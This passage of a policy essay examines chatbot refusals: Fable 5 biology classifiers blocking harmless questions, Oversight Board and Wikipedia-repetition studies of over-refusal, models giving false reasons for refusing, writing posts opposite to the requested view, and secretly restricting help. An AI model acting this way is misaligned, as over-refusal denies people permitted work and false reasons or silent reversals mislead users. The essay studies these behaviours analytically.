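The decision gives future governments a reason to put a content-neutral security argument first when they also dislike what a platform shows. The Court tried to limit this by stressing that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. In January 2026 a new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took over TikTok's American business. The venture gained authority over content moderation as well as data protection. The Court had upheld the law to protect Americans' data, but the law also changed who decides what they see on TikTok.

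### Britain's AI institute drops bias and free speech

Britain went the other way and took speech out of a security body's work. When it founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test advanced models for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists four areas of work: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

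On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

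| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Included | Emphasised: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Included | Still included, according to Kyle's letter |
| Bias | Included | Left to other government programmes |
| Speech | Misinformation included | "Freedom of speech" excluded, misinformation not mentioned |
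| Power to compel tests | None | None |

The announcement was inconsistent about how much had changed. It listed subjects the institute would no longer focus on, yet quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much about bias, but they are hard to reconcile with a founding announcement that named bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

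Politics probably influenced the choice of name. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised governments for being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) described Kyle's message as similar. In his letter, Kyle gave a different reason, saying that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it.

The institute's later research was broader than its new name suggests. In July 2025 its researchers and several university colleagues released a study in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. Training and prompts that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Some of that work may have begun before the renaming, so the study shows only that the renaming did not end research on political speech. The mission on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page,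 to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", is also broad and does not mention security.

The renaming changed no one's legal rights. The institute has always tested models by agreement with developers, and British equality law still applies to an employer that uses a biased hiring tool. But if fewer government scientists look for bias, a rejected applicant will find less public evidence to use in a claim. Nobody has a legal right to make the institute test for bias, so critics could take their objection only to ministers, Parliament and the press.

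### The American institute

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the department announced the institute in 2023, it said the institute would develop standards for safety, security and testing, help authenticate AI-generated content, and let researchers study emerging risks and known impacts. In its 2025 announcement, the department put more weight on helping industry and on testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also told the center to assess foreign models, including for "malign foreign influence".

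Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his predecessors of using the word "security" to control speech, whereas British ministers had used it to indicate that speech was someone else's responsibility. Lutnick still kept national security among the center's main tasks.

Some speech questions were taken up again as security questions. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk, but it also asked the center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That autumn the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. To measure this, a tester has to decide which political statements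 are misleading, much as CISA's staff did in 2020. But the center was evaluating a foreign product and did not ask anyone to remove an American's post.

### "Super Intelligence" and the legal force of a name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, but the administration applies it to all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), reports that the order did not change the legal definition. The order therefore did not change which companies had to follow federal rules on AI. The Commerce Department's November press release on rented chips referred to "American Super Intelligence Technology", but the rule it announced still measures chips by their processing performance.

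A label has legal effect when a law attaches a power, a duty or a standard of review to it and an official with the authority to apply the label does so. One test is to replace the label with another word and see whether anyone's rights or duties change. If Congress removed "foreign adversary controlled application" from the TikTok law, the ban would have nothing to apply to. The Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" also has legal effect, because federal law allows suppliers to be excluded on that ground. Replacing "cognitive infrastructure", the "Security" in the British institute's name or "Super Intelligence" would not change anyone's rights or duties.

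A label without legal effect can still influence where a government puts its staff, money and attention, and it is often harder to challenge because there is no order for a court to review. The Supreme Court issued a final ruling on TikTok's challenge less than nine months after Congress passed the law. The plaintiffs in *Murthy*, by contrast, litigated for nearly four years and settled without a final ruling on whether CISA had violated the First Amendment.

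## What AI models refuse and how it is measured

When a social network removed a post that CISA had forwarded, the user often couldn't tell whether the agency had played a part. Chatbot users face similar uncertainty after a refusal, in which an AI model declines all or part of a request. The same short apology may appear because the developer trained the model to decline, a separate filter stopped the answer, or the business that built the chatbot ruled out the topic.

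### How a refusal comes about

Developers teach a model to decline certain requests after it has learned to predict text. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes two common steps. The developer first trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses. People or other models then pick the better of two responses to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they pick. If they consistently pick a refusal over instructions for making a poison, the model will also tend to refuse similar requests that nobody rated. The developer never specifies exactly which requests the model should refuse, so it may also refuse some harmless questions about poison.

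A developer can also use a separate classifier to check the prompt, the answer or both. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) treat ChatGPT as a combination of the two methods. They interpret earlier research as showing that a user sees an answer only if the language model produces one and OpenAI's moderation filter does not flag the exchange. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 adds a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the requests that a classifier has flagged.

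Usage restrictions are set by contract. A developer's terms may forbid a use that the model would carry out, and the developer can enforce those terms by closing the customer's account. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about terms of this kind.

Users can read the contract, but they rarely see much of the other mechanisms. A refusal from training looks like any other answer. A classifier may produce an error message, such as GPT-5's notice that OpenAI had limited access to some content "for safety reasons". Fable 5's fallbacks to another model are more visible to users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user gets a notice, and a label names the model that answered. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

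Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's restrictions, which limited help with developing rival frontier models. It defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After complaints, it agreed to make the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The secrecy mattered more than it would for a block on malware, because the restriction also protects Anthropic's business. Enigma made a similar complaint about Malwarebytes, but Enigma could see Malwarebytes' warnings.

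### The reasons that come with a refusal

The table below sorts refusals by main reason. The examples come from Anthropic's help page, Dai and colleagues, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board rules on posts for Meta, and this was its first test of AI models.

| Main reason | Example | A second reason that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack | Fable 5 passes a toxicology question to a weaker model | Harm to persons |
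| Illegality | Gemini 3 Pro declines to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the law against insulting royalty | State censorship |
| Harm to persons | GPT-5 declines to repeat Wikipedia's article on medical abortion, citing medical instructions | Political sensitivity |
| Political sensitivity | Claude Opus 4 declines to write a flyer against the Chinese government, citing "sensitive political activities" | Harm to persons, since the answer also mentions risk to individuals |
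| State censorship | DeepSeek's service blocks Wikipedia text on topics that China censors, citing only "risk" | Illegality under Chinese law |

A model's output is unlikely to name state censorship as the reason for a refusal, so outsiders have to infer it from a pattern of refusals or from the laws the developer must follow.

The reasons models do give for refusing are also unreliable. The Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for protest flyers against President Erdogan of Turkey, and in one refusal the model said that the refusal applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers the Board requested against President Trump and all five against King Charles. A language model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, so a plausible reason may be unrelated to what caused the refusal.

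El Touny's own experience shows how hard it is to classify a single refusal. Microsoft's Copilot would not summarise two publications about Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war. It first cited only blocked content, then gave a more detailed reason after further prompting. El Touny thought the refusal could be classed as a matter of developer policy, dangerous information or graphic material, and wrote that it felt "less like protection and more like censorship". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the publications. This suggests that Microsoft could have allowed the request, but the comparison covers only one person's prompts on one subject.

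### Fable 5 and harmless biology questions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

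Users soon complained about refusals. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who said the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Someone else reported that the model would not help edit a security architect's résumé. People can easily call such blocks censorship, since a company is citing safety to keep them from a lawful subject.

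Anthropic confirms in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous and beneficial research can also look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

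The classifier was following the launch rule when it diverted a question about cancer. The diversion was a false positive only when measured against the danger the rule was meant to prevent. An engineer who called the classifier accurate and the immunologist who called it wrong could both be right, because they were judging it by different standards.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new version still catches the dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it generally does, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by the company's later standard. The 85% drop doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September Anthropic said some users would also see roughly 60%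 fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Refusal rates also differed widely between users, which the launch figure of under 5% did not show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. These tests measure ability, so their designers did not select questions for harmlessness, and some of the cybersecurity questions may have been risky. Still, the same filter would have refused a biologist far more often than a novelist.

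The problem is worse when the targets are rare, as they are for the election filter. If 50,000 out of a million sessions trigger a fallback and 50 of those come from people planning an attack, 99.9% of the fallbacks affect somebody else. Anthropic can reasonably accept that ratio if the rare case could kill thousands of people and the other users usually just get an answer from a slightly weaker model.

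A wrongly blocked request can cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests, even if Fable 5 produced no output, to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. American phone companies are not allowed to charge extra for blocking calls and must respond to complaints about it, whereas Anthropic's help page offers Fable 5 users a feedback button.

The evidence supports describing the filter as security more than as censorship. It sorted requests by subject, regardless of anyone's opinion, and Anthropic narrowed the filtering once it had a better filter. It also restricted what many harmless people could learn from the model, which is a fair objection even to a security filter.

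### Harmless articles that models would not repeat

Complaints show that false positives exist but not how common they are. To measure over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), researchers need a large set of harmless items chosen in advance. Dai and colleagues used 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. From July to September 2025, they regularly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the articles, and they ran the same text through OpenAI's moderation filter. Earlier research had found that 20 of the issues were heavily censored on the Chinese web.

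| System | Refused or flagged, all articles | Refused or flagged, sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The low overall rates are reassuring, but many individual refusals make little sense. Violence was the stated reason for 81.5% of the moderation filter's flags, including one on a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. In about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the article's length. One of these refusals was for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, although the model had repeated longer articles hundreds of times.

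Repeating an article word for word is an unusual task. A model that won't copy a page may still discuss its subject, and its developer may have trained it to avoid long copies for copyright reasons. The refusal rates also leave out answers that silently changed or shortened the text, so they understate how often the models failed to comply.

The method's main advantage is that it can detect unannounced changes. In the first week of September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% shortly afterwards. That week the Texas legislature passed a bill letting people sue distributors of abortion medication. The rise for GPT-5 came from only two articles, so the researchers checked GPT-4.1 by running the article "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and failed to comply in some other way the other 12 times. It never refused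 an unrelated article on skilled workers. The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation for GPT-4.1's refusals, but they can't show whether OpenAI was responding to the Texas bill, tightening its medical safety rules or making some other change that had this side effect.

### Requests to criticise governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies on political criticism. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets, such as the president or the ruling party. It used seven prompts and sent each one five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers. Software labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and its labels matched those of human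 reviewers on 97% of a sample.

Two prompts asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when they were about the permissive places and 34% when they were about the restrictive ones.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
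| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models refused the other prompts at similar rates for both groups. In each group, they refused 41% of the Board's requests for a yes-or-no opinion about a government and nearly all requests for material that satirised or justified violence. So they did not simply avoid the restrictive countries as a subject.

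The Board warns that such models may be spreading repressive laws to users in free countries. This is plausible, since some refusals cited those laws and the Board sent its requests from Australia. But the prompts didn't mention Australia, and the flyer prompt described a protest in the country concerned. A model that treated the user as a protester in Bangkok could have refused because Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation but also fits a reluctance to help with any political action. A test that told the model where the user lived would help to show whether it refused because it assumed the user was in the country concerned.

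Taiwan also complicates the Board's explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese speech law can't explain this difference, though sensitivity about relations with China might.

The study compares only ten places, so its result is less precise than it looks from the number of answers. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The difference is very probably real for these models, but its size is uncertain. The Board tested only in English and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so people using the finished chatbots may have seen more refusals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI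 have since released newer models.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. The models may have learned caution from their training data, or the developers may have trained them to avoid putting users in danger or to keep governments happy.

### Chinese models on topics their government restricts

China requires AI companies to make their models' output reflect "core socialist values", so they have a legal reason to have their models avoid certain subjects. DeepSeek's refusal rate on sensitive Chinese topics is about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5, as one would expect under that law.

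Refusal rates can miss much of a model's bias towards a government. In the Oversight Board's test, the two DeepSeek models refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as the American models Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The difference appeared in the opinions the models gave. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2% of its answers about them, so it did not favour governments in general.

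The Board ran DeepSeek's published weights on cloud services based mainly in the United States, with the providers' filters off, so the favourable opinions must come from the weights, and therefore from training. Dai and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, which often returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. That looks like a separate filter, which a company running the weights on its own computers would avoid. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan from Wikipedia. By April it was answering with a statement that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China".

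The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as the most restrictive of eight chatbots. Its paper *That Violates My Policies* found that Qwen3 systematically refused to respond to the prompts. The prompts covered contested social and political issues in general, so the ranking is only indirect evidence of how the models handle topics that Beijing restricts.

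Testing outputs cannot establish whether DeepSeek intended these refusals as a safety measure. For a Chinese company, the question may not have a clear answer, because China's AI rules combine political conformity with national security. A developer there could accurately describe the same filter as legal compliance, content control or protection of the state.

### Answers that reverse the request

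Refusal counts were a better measure when models refused openly. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) reports that refusals to produce controversial content had declined since 2024. The study used more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints. Grok 4 ranked as most open, followed by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote abstract arguments more readily than posts, perhaps because a user can publish a post immediately.

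When the group's partners at Princeton University asked models for posts opposing a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A user who reads the post will probably notice, but one who uses software to publish hundreds of posts may not.

The figure applies to "some models" and is not an average for all eight. The think tank's press release calls such reversals common, while its report page calls the evidence of models arguing against the request modest. A reversed post also doesn't prove that a developer wanted to suppress the opposing view. The model could have misread a request phrased as opposition to a negative statement, or followed the more common view in its training data. If misreading were the cause, reversals should be equally common on both sides of an issue, which a future test could check.

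Dai and colleagues found other partial refusals, especially in GPT-5, which sometimes offered a "neutral" summary or a version without the graphic parts. OpenAI has deliberately moved its models from flat refusals towards safe partial answers. These are often more useful to the user than a refusal, but they also mean that a falling refusal rate can overstate how much more a model will provide.

### What developers' published rules say

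Developers now publish much of their reasoning about refusals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI said its February 2025 revision of the document was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. The company also committed itself to "intellectual freedom". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the text said that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda". In principle, a user could compare a refusal with the listed reasons and object if none applied.

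The comparison would often be inconclusive. The "Stay in bounds" section of OpenAI's document explains how a model should balance users' autonomy with precautions against helping with harm or abuse. This balancing should handle unusual requests better than a fixed list of banned subjects. But it also makes a bad refusal harder to challenge, because OpenAI could defend the refusal as a precaution while the user objects that it disregards autonomy, and the document supports both arguments.

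Companies' published aims predict some of their models' behaviour. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it wants to maximise users' control. In the Oversight Board's test, the Claude models often declined to give a political opinion, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast almost never declined. But the Board found no rule that explained why Claude Sonnet 4 would write a flyer against King Charles but not one against the King of Thailand.

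The rules are also vague on the topics that most affect political speech. The Future of Free Speech found that companies generally define hate speech and disinformation loosely, and that none of the eight developers disclosed the training data and feedback that teach a model what counts as harmful. All six developers in the Board's study tell users not to break local laws, but this doesn't settle which country's law applies when someone in Australia writes about Thailand.

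The Board wants developers to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has influenced a refusal, and to name the country involved. A developer could do this fairly easily when a classifier causes the refusal, because it knows which classifier flagged the user's request. It would be much harder when the refusal comes from training, since the developer may not know what caused it.

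## Refusals as speech, product safety or deception

American law can describe a chatbot's refusal in at least three ways, and courts have hardly begun to choose among them. A court could treat the refusal as the developer's editorial judgment, like a newspaper's decision to leave out a letter, and protect it from the state. It could treat the refusal as a product safety feature, which can make the developer liable when its model fails to refuse. Or it could treat the refusal as evidence that the developer sold people a tool that serves aims other than theirs, which can make the developer liable for steering users without telling them.

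### Refusals as editorial speech

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a full case for treating AI output as protected speech. Barthold is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. The editorial part of the argument has three steps:

1. Choosing what to include in an expressive product, and what to leave out, is itself expression.
2. A developer makes such choices when it selects training data, sets the aims of training and adds guardrails, the rules and filters that make a model decline some requests.
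3. The state may not override those choices because it would prefer a different mix of views.

The first step relies on *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court treated a curated social media feed as protected editing. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot writes an answer for one person instead of arranging other people's posts. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, also compares chatbots to search engines. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy writers complained that a Chinese search engine left their work out of its American results. A federal court in New York held that forcing Baidu to include it would violate the company's editorial discretion. The case closely resembles a chatbot's refusal of a political request, and Baidu won even though it was accused of suppressing the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

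The second step is more doubtful. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett imagined a platform that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide which posts qualify. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" had then made an expressive choice, and left the question open. Barthold answers that some human choice at any point in the process is enough, as long as the end product is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, but the First Amendment protects both paintings and libraries.

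That rule is easy to apply to a chatbot that writes essays, but harder to apply to a model that also books flights or probes a computer network, because those actions are not obviously expressive. The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that AI models serve some purposes that count as speech or editorial activity "and others that do not". The law may therefore need to treat a model's refusal to write a limerick differently from its refusal to break into a server.

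The answer to Barrett's question also depends on the refusal. People at Anthropic chose Fable 5's broad block on biology questions, but probably nobody at OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 should refuse encyclopedia articles for their length. A developer can therefore claim the biology block as editing much more convincingly than the length refusals. The best evidence for that claim would be written rules that predict what the model refuses, so a developer that keeps its rules vague weakens its own constitutional claim.

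The objection to the third step is that many laws affect a speech product without rebalancing anyone's views. Barthold accepts that the state may regulate a developer's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and may ban the use of a model for discriminatory hiring. The dispute is about rules on what a model may tell people, and Barthold expects most current proposals to fail strict scrutiny. A ban limited to detailed instructions for mass-casualty weapons would have a better chance than a ban on "harmful" answers, because the government's interest is stronger and the law would restrict less speech.

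### The user's right to receive an answer

Barthold's other argument rests on the reader's rights, so it does not depend on whether anyone at the developer was speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the recipient's rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court held that a state could not make a bookseller liable for an obscene book if he did not know its contents. Such liability would have led him to stock only books he had inspected, leaving the public with fewer to read.

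This right seldom helps a user whose request a chatbot has refused, because only the state can violate it. But if a state required every chatbot to decline questions about abortion pills, users could challenge the law themselves. They might also have a claim if officials coerced a developer into adding such a refusal. As in *Murthy*, they would have to prove that the pressure caused the refusal.

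### Guardrails as part of a product

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design. If a refusal is treated as a safety feature, it resembles the guard on a power saw, and leaving it out can be the defect.

The best-known test is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued the chatbot's maker, which asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited Barrett's question about human choice, but let the company rely on its users' right to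 receive speech. She also allowed product claims based on defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than on the ideas in its conversations.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is one trial judge's preliminary decision and does not bind other courts.

Each premise of the product argument has met an objection:

- **A chatbot is a product.** Courts have usually applied product liability to physical goods, not ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a product claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. But the judges suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.
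- **Guardrails are part of its design.** Barthold replies that a chatbot exists to produce speech, so a duty to design it safely is a duty to censor. A book is also a product, but its message does not make it defective: "When a book binding explodes, call me."
- **A safer design was available.** Developers already make their models refuse many things, which helps plaintiffs here. But a stricter guardrail also blocks more harmless requests, and a fair comparison of designs has to count those.
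- **The missing guardrail caused the injury.** Suicide rarely has a single cause. As Barthold notes, American courts by default do not hold a defendant liable for another person's suicide unless the two had a special relationship.

Judge Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas works well for age checks and time limits, which do not depend on what the chatbot says. It works badly for refusals, because nobody can specify a guardrail against discussing methods of suicide without referring to the content of the conversation. This guardrail might have mattered most, but it is also the most open to a First Amendment defence.

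Refusals are central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, treat OpenAI's published rules for its models as design documents. They allege that the company once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and loosened that rule in May 2024, while still requiring it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Seven similar suits followed in California that November. OpenAI was free to change the rules if the court treats them as editorial policy, but if it treats them as a safety specification, the change looks like removing a safety feature from a product.

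Product liability gives developers a reason to make their chatbots refuse more. Someone injured after a chatbot answers a question may sue for damages, but a refusal usually causes no physical injury and gives the user no claim. A developer that considered only this risk would make its chatbot refuse too many questions, just as the bookseller in *Smith* would have removed too many books from his shelves.

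Legislatures have also begun to require guardrails directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that operate companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a chatbot refuses a request because of that law, the refusal results from a state requirement, so a user could invoke the right to receive information. In response, California could point to its strong interest in preventing suicide and self-harm, especially when the users are children.

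### The FTC's deception theory

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The deadline was 11 March, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The FTC (2026) released its proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the agency's usual test for deception. A company breaks the law if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer the technology allows. A company that deliberately steers its system towards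 another goal without telling users is therefore likely to deceive them, whatever its motive. The statement does not treat ordinary errors, often called hallucinations, as deception.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists two more: building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the theory could also reach companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

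In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) points to a footnote in the proposal that exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content the First Amendment does not protect. A security label therefore directly affects oversight, because the FTC would accept an undisclosed limit if its purpose was cybersecurity but might call it deceptive if its purpose was equity.

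Sayyed, a former FTC official, thinks the exemption may be good policy but does not follow from deception law, because an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. On this view, the FTC must require disclosure of both kinds of limit or neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Such evidence may well exist, since most people would probably expect a chatbot to refuse to write malware, while fewer would expect it to alter historical facts. The FTC could test this with a survey.

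The exemption also leaves out much safety work. A textbook explanation of how a pathogen causes disease is lawful, protected speech unrelated to cybersecurity. As Sayyed describes the footnote, a developer that blocks such explanations would have to rely on disclosure or on what users already expect. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the FTC does not define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins.

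### Objections to the FTC's premises

Most of the detailed comments on the proposal dispute its premises. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) want the FTC to withdraw it, while Sayyed and ICLE want substantial revisions.

| The FTC's premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI companies promise the best possible answer | Slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, which ordinary people do not take literally |
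| Consumers expect no undisclosed aims | The FTC's figure that people accept over 90% of answers unchecked shows that they rely on AI, not what they believe about its training |
| Steering moves the model away from an accurate answer | A model has no neutral setting, because developers make choices throughout training |
| The difference matters to consumers | The FTC presumes this for the whole industry and should prove it case by case |

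ICLE adds that the companies' own terms contradict the supposed promise. OpenAI, for instance, warns that accuracy "will never reach 100%". This is a weak answer to the FTC's theory, because users who are warned about mistakes have not been told that the developer deliberately gave the model another goal.

The objection about neutrality is stronger, because people have to choose which answers training rewards. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems. The FTC can still prove some cases without finding a neutral model. If a company advertised that its chatbot never avoided political topics, but its internal rules required the chatbot to avoid them, the agency could compare the advertisement with the rules.

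A visible refusal fits the deception theory poorly, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows the model has not helped. The theory fits better where the user cannot see the limit, as with Anthropic's initially hidden restriction on helping people build rival models. It also fits better for the posts in which models argued for the opposite of what users requested, if a developer caused the reversal on purpose. A visible refusal could still mislead if the model gave a false reason for it, but the FTC would have to show that the reason affected what consumers bought or used.

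### Disclosure and Colorado's law

Under the FTC's proposal, a company may steer its model if it tells users clearly enough to change what they expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more prominent the further the model departs from users' expectations. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the agency gives little guidance on the wording. Fable 5's practice of naming the weaker model that answered a blocked question seems close to what the FTC wants, because the user sees the notice when it matters.

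The FTC also argues that federal law may override Colorado's new AI law, even though the state narrowed it in May. A developer might change accurate outputs to avoid liability if customers use them in ways that discriminate. If the developer hid the change, it would deceive its users, and the FTC says a state law that requires deception "obviously conflicts" with federal law.

The disclosure remedy undermines this argument, since a developer could obey both laws by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users. Sayyed makes this point, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with federal law as well. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, and courts give little weight to an agency's informal views on preemption. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests a better argument for the FTC, that Colorado's law obstructs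 the federal purpose by pressing developers to make changes they would struggle to disclose fully, though no court has tested this argument.

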